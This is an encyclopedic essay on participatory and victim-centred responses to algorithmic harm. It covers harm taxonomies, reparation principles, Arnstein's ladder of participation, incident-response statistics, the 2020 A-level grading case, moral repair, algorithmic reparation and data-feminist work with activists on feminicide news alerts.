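# Participatory and Victim-Centred Approaches to Algorithmic Harm

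## Algorithmic harm, its victims and the idea of participation

Participatory and victim-centred approaches to algorithmic harm give people harmed by an automated system a say in what happens next. Governments and companies use such systems to check benefit claims, screen job applicants, watch public places and rank search results. When a system goes wrong, the organisation that runs it usually investigates the fault, decides whether it owes anyone anything and chooses whether to switch the system back on. Participatory and victim-centred approaches challenge this arrangement, drawing on older traditions including human rights law, work with survivors of violence, trade unionism and city planning.

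An algorithmic harm is a setback to the interests of a person or group caused by the design, deployment or use of an algorithmic system, whether or not the system uses machine learning. A spreadsheet formula that wrongly cuts off someone's housing benefit causes an algorithmic harm, just as a neural network making the same error would.

### Five kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five categories. Allocative harm is the loss of money, opportunities or information, typically among groups that already had less of them, as when hiring software ranks men's applications above women's. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group. For example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in 2013 that online searches for first names associated with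 Black people brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some people than for others. In one test, speech recognition software got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Interpersonal harm covers damage to relationships and to people's control over their own lives. In one case, a woman who had left a controlling partner discovered that a second person was connected to her car through its app. Social-system harm affects institutions or society, as when automated accounts fake a broad consensus to sway a vote.

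A single event can belong to several categories. When a fraud-detection system wrongly accuses someone, she loses income, and if the system flags people of her nationality more readily than others, it also portrays the whole group as cheats. Shelby and colleagues include "loss of agency" among interpersonal harms, and it grows worse when people cannot contest a decision or have it corrected. On that view, the lack of a working appeal is part of the harm, and an institution that decides the whole remedy alone may add to the harm it means to repair.

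Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are biased. They searched mainly academic computing literature with a largely Eurocentric outlook and did not survey the work of community campaigns. The categories capture well how researchers describe harm, but people who have experienced it might categorise it differently.

### Who is affected

Many people harmed by an algorithmic system never use it. In a welfare office, for example, a caseworker reads the risk score, while the claimant may not know that it exists. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes such decision makers from "decision subjects" and warns that subjects are badly placed to contest a result when the decision maker has no incentive to take their side.

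Whether AI mostly harms its users or other people depends on the technology. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system, such as someone depicted in a fake pornographic image without their knowledge. In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of every kind, the user was usually the one harmed. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to real differences between generative and older AI. Method may also play a part, since they coded their incidents by hand and the earlier team used language models. Both studies rely on reported incidents, and slow, cumulative harms are seldom reported.

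Some harms have no identifiable victim. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risk statements that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. For 98% of social-system harms, the company had disclosed no risk of that type before the incident or in its next filing, compared with 33% for outright system failures. The researchers' explanation is that damage to the public at large rarely gives any individual a claim, so it costs the company little. This remains an inference, because they had data on what companies disclosed but not on what the incidents cost. It does point to a difficulty for any approach that begins with the victim, since some harms have no one who can come forward as a victim.

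The terms for people who have been harmed carry different assumptions. "Victim" is largely a legal term for a person who is owed something. "Survivor" is common in work against sexual and domestic violence, where it stresses what a person has come through and can still do, so it is an awkward term for someone overcharged by a pricing algorithm. "Affected community" requires no proof of individual injury and includes both people exposed to a system and groups that suffer together, but it can suggest that they all share one view. *Reimagining Victims' Reparations* (Ríos Oyola, Snell and Tamayo Gómez, 2025) similarly criticises official schemes for often treating victims as one homogeneous category regardless of race, gender, sexuality and class.

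### Where the victim-centred approach comes from

A victim-centred approach starts from the needs, safety and choices of those harmed and gives them a say in the response. Its main legal source is the *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2005. The text defines a victim as anyone who has suffered harm, individually or collectively, through a gross violation of human rights law or a serious violation of the law of war. Harm includes emotional suffering and economic loss. The term "victim" can extend to close family, dependants and people harmed while helping victims, and it applies whether or not anyone has identified or convicted the perpetrator.

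Such a person has a right to equal and effective access to justice, to prompt reparation, and to information about the violation and how to seek redress. Victims may also seek to learn what caused their victimisation, a provision that would have far-reaching effects if it applied to secret software. Reparation takes five forms: restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation, rehabilitation through medical, psychological, legal and social services, "satisfaction" (such as a public apology or disclosure of the truth), and guarantees that the violation will not recur. States should also take care that legal and administrative procedures do not traumatise victims again.

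Few algorithmic harms meet the Principles' threshold of a gross violation of human rights. A wrongful benefit debt, for example, seldom does. Even for harms that meet it, the Principles create no new legal obligations. They are used here as a partial model, because they let victims claim a good deal but give them little say in decisions. The preamble recalls that the International Criminal Court lets victims take part in its proceedings, but only at stages the Court considers appropriate.

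The other source is practical work with people who have lived through violence. *Our Survivor-Centred Practice* describes how Korea Future, a human rights group, does this work. Its investigators obtain informed consent before they collect, use or share testimony, and survivors may withdraw consent at any point. The investigators also explain what will happen to the data, train in recognising trauma and use survivors' comments in later work. The right to withdraw gives survivors real power, but only over their own testimony. On the wider response, the group speaks of consulting survivors and responding to their priorities.

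Ríos Oyola and colleagues argue that consultation is not enough. They say official programmes often hand out payments without asking anyone and treat victims as objects of benevolence rather than as political agents. They point to Iraq, where a coalition of civil society groups worked with survivors of sexual slavery under the Islamic State to shape the Yazidi Female Survivors Law. They write as advocates and rely on examples, and they say little about how often such efforts succeed. They also lean towards transformative justice, which seeks to change the conditions that made a harm possible, rather than restorative justice, which seeks repair through acknowledgement and dialogue.

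### Participation as a political demand

Participation means taking part in decisions about a system or a remedy, and it ranges from receiving information to making the decision. In computing, the idea came from trade unions. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to examine new technology from the workers' point of view, and its project with researchers ran from 1971 to 1973. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, list technology agreements, textbooks and vocational training among the results. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, describes two later projects in the same tradition, whose researchers believed that the interests of managers and workers conflict and openly sided with the workers.

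From 1977, Sweden's Joint Regulation Act obliged employers to negotiate with the local union before major changes in production and gave unions access to the documents that management relied on, but the employer decided if the two sides could not agree. Ehn records considerable disappointment among union members who had expected more.

The best-known project, UTOPIA (1981–84), had newspaper graphic workers design their own page make-up system using mock-ups, in which paper boxes stood in for a mouse and a laser printer. The vendor ran short of capital before it had a commercial product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticise the project for serving skilled graphic workers at the expense of the women who typed in the text. Union participation still left out some of the people whose jobs were at stake. *Participatory AI* (2025) proposes extending the Scandinavian tradition to AI, both in and outside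 the workplace.

In Colombia, participation began with research. Participatory Methods' *The participatory research of Orlando Fals Borda* describes how Fals Borda, a sociologist, came to think after two decades at the National University that the social science of the global North did not fit Latin American societies. In the early 1970s he and three colleagues founded La Rosca, a research circle that worked alongside social movements. On the Caribbean coast they joined peasants who were occupying large estates. Activists and researchers settled the questions together, so the peasants helped decide what to ask, whereas the unions had bargained over technology that employers wanted to bring in. Elders recalled earlier land struggles at village meetings, and an artist sketched what he heard and changed the drawings when the audience corrected him. The finished histories went back to the villages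 as comics. This method, in which people investigate their own situation in order to change it, became known as participatory action research. By April 1977 it had enough of a following for Fals Borda to gather nearly 130 delegates in Cartagena, according to the UNESCO Chair CBRSR's *Continuing the Cartagena Journey*.

Participation has also served the people in charge. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, recall that British administrators in 1920s Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the appearance of shared government, which critics today might call participation washing. American corporations took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products at lower cost, without needing to benefit the people who helped design them.

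### Arnstein's ladder and one claimant

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) equated participation with power that would let people excluded from politics and the economy help to set goals, spend tax money and run programmes. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials seat people on rubber-stamp committees or try to cure them of their supposed failings. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials still decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people increasing degrees of real power.

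In a hypothetical case, a welfare office's computer system mixes up a claimant's records with those of another woman of the same name. It wrongly flags the claimant for hiding wages, stops her payments and issues a demand for £3,000.

If the office only informs her, she receives a letter explaining that a data match flagged her case, which records it used and how to appeal. The letter is useful because she can spot the stranger's wages and get her own money back, but the matching continues, and the next woman with a common name gets the same letter.

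Suppose the office then consults by surveying people it wrongly flagged. The claimant replies that the appeal deadline was too short and that nobody answered the telephone. The office may or may not act on this. Her answers also depend on what she thinks is possible. Arnstein noted that poor mothers repeatedly asked for small playgrounds in surveys, and that many did not know prepaid health insurance might have been an option. The claimant may likewise ask for a clearer letter because no one has told her that the office could suspend the matching altogether.

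Under partnership, she would belong to a claimants' association with seats on a joint board, and the office could not restart the matching or set repayment terms until the two sides had negotiated. Arnstein thought this worked best when citizens' leaders answered to an organised community, were paid for their time and could hire and fire their own lawyers and technicians. Residents in Philadelphia came close, winning five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their organisation and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council, which kept the final veto. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those negotiated only after angry demands from residents.

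Under citizen control, claimants would run the checking service themselves. They could vote to scrap the matching and employ people to examine doubtful cases, and outsiders could change the arrangement only on terms the claimants had negotiated. Parliament would still set the budget and the rules of entitlement. Arnstein accepted such limits. She wrote that no one has absolute control and that no Model City met her standard for the top rung.

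She acknowledged that the ladder simplifies. Neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, in reality there might be 150 rungs, and the drawing leaves out obstacles such as officials' racism and paternalism and the difficulty of organising people who have stopped expecting anything.

The ladder also doesn't specify what people have power over, only how much power they have. The claimant might want to influence the system (whether the office matches records at all, and with what checks), the remedy for past harm (her arrears, an apology and the correction of her file), and future rules, such as a law requiring a person to review every accusation before payments stop. She could be on a different rung for each, for example negotiating compensation as a partner but only receiving a leaflet about the software. Claimants may also disagree about which to pursue first. Someone behind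 with the rent may prefer a quick payment to a two-year fight over legislation.

Agency here means knowing, being heard, choosing and being able to refuse. Knowing comes first in practice, since a person cannot contest a data match she has never heard of. Birhane and colleagues hold that people must know they are participating for it to count as participation. Being heard requires someone with authority to listen and reply. Choosing requires more than being heard; when the Swedish unions' talks broke down, the employer decided alone. As for refusal, Birhane and colleagues count abstaining as a possible form of participation, citing a study of older adults who declined to take part in a technology project. The claimant can decline to sit on a board or withdraw her testimony from an inquiry, but she is less free to refuse the data match if the only way to avoid it is to give up the benefit.

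## What a remedy contains and how often people get one

Suppose the welfare office cancels its £3,000 demand and restores the claimant's payments. Whether it has done enough depends on what justice requires. The three main answers are punitive, restorative and transformative justice, and *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) draws on all three to judge how companies and governments respond when AI harms people.

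### Three views of the same error

Punitive justice punishes wrongdoers in proportion to the harm, for example with a fine, a prosecution or a dismissal. A regulator might fine the office for pursuing the claimant over another woman's wages, or the office might discipline the manager who approved the data matching without a human check. A penalty marks the act as wrong and gives other offices a reason to be careful. But the fine goes to the state, and an office that expects punishment has a reason to admit as little as possible.

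Restorative justice starts by asking the claimant what the accusation did to her and what she needs now. She might need the money she is owed, a letter to her landlord explaining the missed rent, or a meeting where an official apologises and explains the mistake. Repairing her relationship with the office requires honesty from its staff and some willingness from her, and she may prefer to take the money and have no further contact.

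Supporters of transformative justice look beyond her file to the conditions that produced the error. They would ask why the office treats a data match as proof and why it stops payments before anyone has checked. They want to reform institutions, redistribute power and let communities lead the design of systems. The conditions they want to change include racism, ableism and economic injustice. Such reform could do the most for future claimants.

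### What happened after 1,060 incidents

Xiao and colleagues studied which responses people actually get, using the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. Three researchers reviewed all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024. They found 671 in which somebody had done more than make a public statement, for instance by issuing refunds or redesigning a product. From a random sample of 200 of these, they listed ten types of action under four goals: acknowledgement, attribution (working out who is responsible), remedy and reform. They found no new type of action in twenty further incidents.

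A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then coded the full set. On a test sample of 200 incidents, its coding matched that of human coders 87% of the time on whether an action had occurred and 79% on who had taken it. Acknowledgement appeared in 54% of incidents, attribution in 47%, reform in 28% and remedy in 15%. More than one group could initiate the same action, so the numbers in the last column of the table can add up to more than the total.

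| Goal | Action | Incidents | Main initiators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Statement by the responsible party | 541 (51%) | AI companies 489, users who caused harm 76 |
| Acknowledgement | Public outcry | 95 (9%) | General public 70, affected users 28, advocacy groups 16 |
| Attribution | Investigation | 357 (34%) | Regulators and government 220, media 77, AI companies 72 |
| Attribution | Legal action | 176 (17%) | Affected users 84, advocacy groups 44, affected non-users 27, regulators and government 23 |
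| Remedy | Penalty | 114 (11%) | Regulators and government 101 |
| Remedy | Compensation | 65 (6%) | AI companies 53 |
| Reform | Content removal or product recall | 121 (11%) | AI companies 97 |
| Reform | Design change | 112 (11%) | AI companies 109 |
| Reform | Change of law or policy | 79 (7%) | Regulators and government 54, AI companies 29 |
| Reform | Discontinuation | 47 (4%) | AI companies 39 |

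Even these figures make the response look better than it was. "Acknowledgement" includes denials. When Tesla was sued over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault, and that counts as a statement by the responsible party. "Remedy" includes fines, which generally go to regulators. Compensation is the only action on the list that directly gives the people harmed anything, and it occurred in 6% of incidents. The list has no separate entry for reversing a decision or for medical and psychological support, although the UN principles on reparation cover both. The study therefore can't show how often people got a wrong decision overturned.

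Affected people appear mostly at the start, when they complain or sue, and rarely afterwards. Together, affected users and non-users account for more legal actions than advocacy groups and regulators do. The paper's discussion section reverses this comparison, and the language model scored only 67% on identifying who had sued, so the exact split is uncertain. Affected people initiated none of the recalls, design changes, discontinuations or policy changes.

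However, counting who initiated an action misses the people who influenced it. FaceApp, a photo-editing app, withdrew a "hot" filter after users and critics objected that it favoured European features. The company made that decision under pressure. Still, Xiao and colleagues found almost no evidence that anyone had consulted affected people about a response or involved them in designing one. Companies and lawyers usually decided whether to pay compensation, how much, and to whom.

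Regulators' cases were the most likely to have concrete consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Journalists sometimes exposed a harm but could not stop it. The Rikers Island jail kept using a violence-analysis system supplied by the consultancy McKinsey even after the news organisation ProPublica reported on it. Only 29% of incidents involved an action taken by more than one kind of group.

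News reports favour dramatic cases and well-known companies, which probably attract more investigations and lawsuits than a quiet error in a benefits office. They also miss private settlements and internal changes, so some people will have received remedies that nobody recorded. The repository leaves out a claimant whose debt is cancelled over the telephone, as well as one who pays £3,000 she never owed. Court cases were often unfinished when the researchers looked, and some will have ended in compensation since. The model that did the coding also got four of its twenty test cases on compensation wrong, and a few dozen errors either way would noticeably change a total of 65. The 6% is best read as a rough estimate for publicised incidents.

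### After the system is switched off

Withdrawing a system was the rarest response, and it leaves much harm unrepaired. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) also used the AIAAIC repository, to study systems that their owners had abandoned. In most cases where the algorithm had already been in use, the owners never reconsidered the harmful decisions they had made with it. None offered reparations for psychological, representational or interpersonal harm. Some simply rebranded. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime-prediction product, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica.

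*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "algorithmic imprint" for the lasting effect of an algorithm on data, working practices, relationships and people's wellbeing after its owner has stopped using it. Its case study is the 2020 grading of A levels, British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries.

When the exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual and the exam boards calculated grades instead. Teachers estimated each student's grade in each subject, then ranked the students without ties. An algorithm adjusted the estimates using the ranking and the school's results in earlier years. Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers to learn how this worked out in Bangladesh.

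The method assumed that schools worked like British ones. Students in Bangladesh often leave serious study to the last 30 to 60 days before an exam, and only a minority of the schools in the study had kept thorough records of earlier work, which had never mattered before. Schools rushed to fill the gap, and some set mock exams from the past five to ten years of papers in every subject. No participant said the boards had asked for their views. The boards did not explain the calculation until around 31 July, about six weeks after the deadline for submitting grades.

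The results came out on 11 August. Students couldn't reach the boards, so they blamed their teachers, one of whom missed 83 calls in two hours. After protests around the world, the Cambridge board withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August and promised that no grade would be lower than the teacher's estimate. All 33 students' grades rose or stayed the same, and many students in Bangladesh apologised to their teachers.

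By then, however, the algorithm had influenced the estimates. Teachers had ranked students without ties only because the algorithm needed the data in that form. A teacher with two equally good students had to place one above the other, and this affected the grades teachers gave. The boards kept those grades and never asked for new ones. Every teacher the researchers asked said they would have graded differently without the ranking.

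Teachers had also done the extra work without pay and taken the blame for a system they had no say in. Students described a sense of injustice that remained after their grades improved. A commentator in The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, wrote that many friends and relatives had kept quiet about their children's results until the revised grades arrived.

The ranking is the best evidence for an imprint, because the teachers could say exactly how the algorithm's requirements had influenced the final grades. However, the interviews don't show how much any student's grade changed. The evidence on feelings is weaker. Interviews began almost a year after the results, and in the second round the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint before asking people to reflect, which may have encouraged them to describe lasting damage. The pandemic also caused some of the distress.

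An imprint can also remain in a database. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how risk scores enter an organisation's records as if they were facts and then influence later decisions. The claimant's false flag could prompt closer scrutiny of her next application, long after the office had scrapped the matching software. Frimpong proposes a checklist for organisations to follow when withdrawing a system: to preserve the record of its decisions, review what went wrong, repair the damage, let people contest outcomes and name someone responsible for whatever remains. He expects organisations to adopt it only under outside pressure, such as regulation or conditions in public contracts.

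### Moral repair

In *After Harm*, Wong and Rieder (2025) use the Ofqual case to argue that shutting down a system, reversing its decisions and paying compensation may still not be enough. Those steps treat harm as a loss to make good, but a serious wrong also damages a person's standing as an equal and their trust in others. Wong and Rieder build on the philosopher Margaret Walker, who argued in *Moral Repair* (2006) that nobody can undo a wrong, but how people respond to it matters. Her aim was a morally adequate relationship, which the two sides may never have had, rather than a return to the old one.

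Wong and Rieder adapt Walker's list of six tasks to algorithms. The first step is to identify the people who built, deployed or authorised the system and hold them to account. In Bangladesh, this would have moved the blame from the teachers to the exam boards. Those responsible must also acknowledge the harm and address it, by reversing decisions and paying compensation where needed, and by admitting fault, apologising and promising that it won't happen again. The boards reversed the grades but, according to one student, never openly acknowledged that they were removing the algorithm.

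Repair also requires the wider community to ask whether its moral standards were missing or too weak, and then to reaffirm them. For A levels, that could mean deciding whether a school's past results should ever lower a student's grade. The fourth element is to restore confidence that the people who design and run such systems will respect those standards, and the fifth is to rebuild reasonable hope that those who uphold the standards deserve trust. The sixth is to reconnect wrongdoers with the people they harmed, with mutual respect. Wong and Rieder accept that this may be difficult after a serious injury. They say that in the Ofqual case, developers and others responsible should have engaged directly with students and teachers.

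Some of these elements are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether an office has apologised, but it's hard to tell whether it has rebuilt hope, because a good publicity campaign might look much the same. Wong and Rieder want institutions to ask what victims need and to listen to them, but their six elements are mainly duties for wrongdoers and communities. None lets victims decide when the repair is complete or refuse to take part. They also recommend moral repair to prevent a loss of trust in algorithmic services, but the claimant may have good reason to go on distrusting an office that apologises and keeps the software.

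In some cases nobody seems responsible, because the harm arose from a combination of developers, users, data and software. Wong and Rieder tentatively suggest that the community should then repair the harm by supporting victims and upholding the standards that the system breached. This could spare people what Walker calls a "second injury", the humiliation of complaining and being ignored. But it might also make it easy for a company to pass its obligations on to the community. It is also unclear which community should have acted for students in Dhaka whose grades came from Britain.

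### Algorithmic reparation

Moral repair works best when somebody has wronged somebody else. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) address inequality that no single party caused and that algorithms learn from data and pass on. They criticise fair machine learning, which tries to correct the problem mathematically, usually in one of three ways. Anti-classification keeps attributes such as race and gender, and proxies for them, out of the calculation. Classification parity requires a model to make errors at similar rates for different groups. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same likelihood for every group. In their view, all three methods rest on the assumption that society rewards merit, and that removing bias from the code will therefore make the results fair.

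Their example of anti-classification is a hiring tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon left out gender but trained the model on ten years of its own hiring, which was mostly of men. The model learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges. When Amazon tried to correct this, the model picked up new proxies for gender, and the company eventually abandoned the tool. The case is good evidence that leaving out an attribute can fail, but weaker evidence about the other two methods. Frimpong also points out that nobody independently audited the tool.

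A reparative system would direct resources towards people whom institutions have long denied them. A developer who wants a hiring algorithm to be fair tries to make gender irrelevant to the score, whereas one pursuing reparation might use gender to offset the obstacles that women have faced in the industry. Davis and colleagues also include abolishing a system among the options, so the second developer might conclude that the company shouldn't use an algorithm to hire at all. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) later made the case for reparation at book length.

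Critics ask who would owe reparation, and to whom. In law, reparation normally requires a culprit, a victim and a demonstrable link between them, so some theorists object to using the word for structural inequality. Davis and colleagues don't dispute the poor fit, but reply that most oppression works through institutions, language and habits, so a remedy that depends on finding a culprit will miss it. This explains why courts overlook such harm, but it doesn't settle who should pay or who should qualify. Philosophers disagree even about what "reparation" means, as Zhang (2023) notes in a discussion of housing in *Redress and worldmaking*.

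Helping a group may also do nothing for the individuals already harmed. A woman whom Amazon's hiring tool had marked down would gain nothing from a replacement designed to repair past discrimination unless she applied again. Algorithmic reparation is therefore closer to transformative justice than to a remedy for her, and she could reasonably want both transformative justice and a remedy.

Deliberately using group membership may also be unlawful. Anti-classification corresponds to the legal principle of equal protection, so a system designed to depart from it is open to legal challenge. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, which could rule out a hiring model that adds points for women. An employer takes less legal risk by dropping a criterion that disadvantages women for no good reason, or by scrapping the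 tool.

### What governments offer

People seeking any kind of justice often need a public body that can make the other side act. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed national AI governance in 135 countries, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Researchers in each country recorded government policies, signs that officials had carried them out, and the activity of civil society organisations. The average score was about 35 out of 100.

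The index covers redress, but its headline findings don't include the number of countries where people can obtain it. They do cover several things that redress depends on. Only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, so a claimant in most countries has no such rule to help her discover that a data match led to her debt. Just 28 countries have set up independent oversight bodies. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a policy framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the global South. Of 215 recent frameworks, 164 are non-binding, which gives people who have been harmed little to enforce.

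Adams and colleagues also found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI systems posing unacceptable risks, a category that includes mass surveillance and social scoring. People harmed by these systems may have to seek redress from the same government that used them.

The scores rate national policy, and a person's chance of getting a remedy can be better or worse than expected from her country's score. An ordinary benefits tribunal may cancel a wrongful debt in a country with no AI policy, and an office in a high-scoring country may ignore complaints.

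Participation is uncommon as well. Thirty-six countries, or 27%, have working mechanisms for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance, and the researchers found only 31 instances of multi-stakeholder consultation in records of how governments implemented their policies. Neither figure shows whether taking part changed a decision. The mechanisms are also for organisations, which may or may not include the people harmed. For example, a digital rights charity could sit on a national committee without meeting anyone who had received a wrongful debt notice.

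## Data feminism as a working method

A seat on a national committee gives an organisation little influence over choices that a project team made long before, such as which problem to solve, which data to use and how to categorise people. Data feminism is a set of principles for making those choices. It draws on intersectional feminism, which holds that inequalities of gender, race and class combine, so a system that works for women in general may still fail Black or Indigenous women. Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT and Lauren Klein of Emory University set out seven principles in their book *Data Feminism* (2020). *The Seven Principles of Data Feminism* describes its subject as power: who has it, who doesn't and how people can change that.

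### The principles in practice

Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) applied the seven principles to AI in *Data Feminism for AI* and suggested two more. The case of the welfare office that wrongly demanded £3,000 from a claimant can show what a project team would do differently under each principle.

The first principle is to examine power. Before looking at any data, a team would ask who commissioned the system, who gains from it and who is harmed by its mistakes. It might ask why the office has software to detect overpayments but none to detect underpayments. Klein and D'Ignazio give the example of American landlords, who can buy scores based on tenants' eviction and arrest records. Tenants have no comparable tool to check whether a landlord evicts people unfairly.

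Challenging power, the second principle, means acting on the answers. The team could build the missing tool for tenants, or help claimants compile their own record of wrongful debts. Such a record is counterdata, which affected people or their allies collect because official data are missing, wrong or biased against them. The team should also be prepared to build nothing, since Klein and D'Ignazio want every project to start by asking whether a technical solution is appropriate.

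The third principle is to rethink binaries and hierarchies, starting with the division of people into men and women. A team following this principle would question its categories before training a model on them. For example, if the office marks every case as "fraud" or "no fraud", its staff have nowhere to record that the office itself made a mistake.

The fourth principle, to elevate emotion and embodiment, treats what people feel and live through as knowledge. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, a Black woman, used her own face to show how poorly facial recognition software performed. A team at the welfare office would ask the claimant how the debt letter affected her and judge the system by her answer as well as its error rate.

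Embracing pluralism means combining many perspectives and giving priority to local, Indigenous and first-hand knowledge. In practice, much depends on when people are consulted. Researchers studying whether a chatbot might help people through pregnancy surveyed pregnant people and healthcare providers before building anything, and produced a set of values to guide later work.

The sixth principle is to consider context, because unequal social relations shape data. A team would trace where its records came from and publish the limitations of those records. At the welfare office, the team might discover that the software matched wages to claimants by name alone. The seventh principle is to make labour visible. The team would credit and properly pay everyone who worked on the data, including people doing work like that of the Kenyan workers who screened offensive text for ChatGPT.

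Klein and D'Ignazio offer the last two principles, on environmental impact and consent, only as possibilities, and they describe the problems more fully than the procedures. A team concerned about the environment could estimate how much electricity and water a model uses and choose the smallest one that would do the job. On consent, Klein and D'Ignazio cite Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, which defines it as freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. A team following this definition would ask people before training a model on their photographs and would need a way to remove the photographs later. Klein and D'Ignazio also acknowledge feminist criticism that consent focuses too much on the individual, and they suggest developing collective forms of consent.

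The nine principles are commitments for the people running a project, and none gives the claimant a right to enforce it. Her influence therefore depends on whether the team keeps those commitments.

### Counting killings that official records miss

The most developed application of the method concerns feminicide, the gender-related killing of women. Although feminicide is not an algorithmic harm, the work on it is relevant here because activists have helped decide what to count, how to label it and which tasks to leave to software.

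The sociologist Diana Russell introduced the word "femicide" at an international tribunal in 1976, according to *Femicide in the United States*. Latin American activists and scholars later adopted *feminicidio* to include state negligence or complicity. The United Nations estimated that 87,000 women were intentionally killed in 2017, nearly 60% of them by partners or relatives.

Official figures on feminicide are much less complete than those on homicide. *Understudied and underaddressed* cites UN figures showing that records of four in ten killings of women lack the context needed to classify the death, such as the killer's relationship to the victim. American police agencies don't have to report killings to the national system, and fewer than 63% of them contributed to the 2021 figures.

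*Feminicide and counterdata production* (D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues, 2022) explains these gaps using the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's account of how oppression works at several levels. Some countries have no law on feminicide and so collect no data on it, while others have a law but don't implement it properly. News reports blame victims or ignore them, which reduces political pressure to collect data. Families who have suffered violence may be too demoralised to report it.

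Activists have been filling gaps in official data for decades. The Mexican scholar Julia Monárrez Fragoso documented 442 killings of women and girls in Ciudad Juárez between 1993 and 2005, because national statistics omitted the motive and any earlier violence. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes a database of feminicides in Mexico that an activist and geophysicist has kept since 2016, and which showed that official figures were too low. D'Ignazio and colleagues have catalogued more than 150 such efforts around the world. The people who run them want to correct the numbers, challenge state inaction, win public attention and help communities recover.

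D'Ignazio and colleagues interviewed ten activist and civil society projects in six countries. They found that care, memory and justice guided how activists worked with data, and that the difficulty of locating cases and extracting the details added to the strain of reading about violent deaths. Many groups rely on news reports, which activists find, read and copy details from into a spreadsheet one by one, while trying to keep out the sexist or racist assumptions of the coverage.

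Some of the researchers were feminicide data activists, and they say they wrote from within the movement and did not set out to evaluate it. The study is therefore better evidence of how activists work and what they need than of how complete or accurate their databases are.

### Designing a news alert with activists

The interviews informed Data Against Feminicide, a collaboration between academics, activists and civil society groups that developed two tools. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places and dates in an article. The other is an email alert that finds articles likely to report a feminicide. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) presents the work as an attempt to apply feminist and participatory methods from the start, whereas most research on fairness tries to correct systems that already exist.

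The activists influenced which problem the software would address. They were short of time and worn down by reading, so the team designed the software to reduce both burdens. Reading many articles about the same death was especially exhausting, so the alert groups those articles together. The activists also opposed automating the whole process, so the software suggests articles and people decide what to record. As Klein and D'Ignazio recount, the activists believed that no definition of feminicide would fit every place, and they saw recording each case as a way of honouring the woman who had died.

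Researchers and activists collected the training examples together. One partner group supplied a search query and helped sort the results into relevant and irrelevant articles, and other groups sent more examples. Suresh and colleagues describe repeatedly looking for examples where the model was weak and asking whom their definition of feminicide included or left out. The standard English and Spanish models were each trained on about 400 hand-labelled articles.

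For the pilot, the team used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate the probability that an article reported a feminicide. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) gives the results on 74 articles kept out of training. The model classified 81% of them correctly and found 93% of those that were about feminicide. The team had reason to value the second figure more, because an activist can delete an irrelevant article but won't know about one she never receives. With only 74 articles, a different sample could easily have changed either figure by several percentage points.

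Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues describe the alert in *News as Data for Activists*. Each day it runs a group's search terms through three news services, one of which covers more than 60,000 sources. It extracts and scores the text of each article, and by default keeps articles that score at least 0.75. It then picks out people, ages and dates, groups articles that seem to describe the same event, and emails the group a list.

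Seven groups tested the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. They attended an introductory session, completed weekly surveys, joined a focus group halfway through and met the researchers again at the end. Three groups in Latin America and one in the United States tracked all feminicides in their area. They found several cases a week through the alert, including some they would otherwise have missed. The other three, all in the United States, tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women. They sometimes received nothing useful, or so many irrelevant articles that the alert took more time than it saved.

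In the surveys, the groups rated their agreement that the tools had made the week's work easier or less taxing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| What the group tracked | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in incidents involving police officers | 2.75 |
| All killings of Black women within the scope of feminicide | 2.83 |
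| All feminicides in an area (four groups) | 3.86 |

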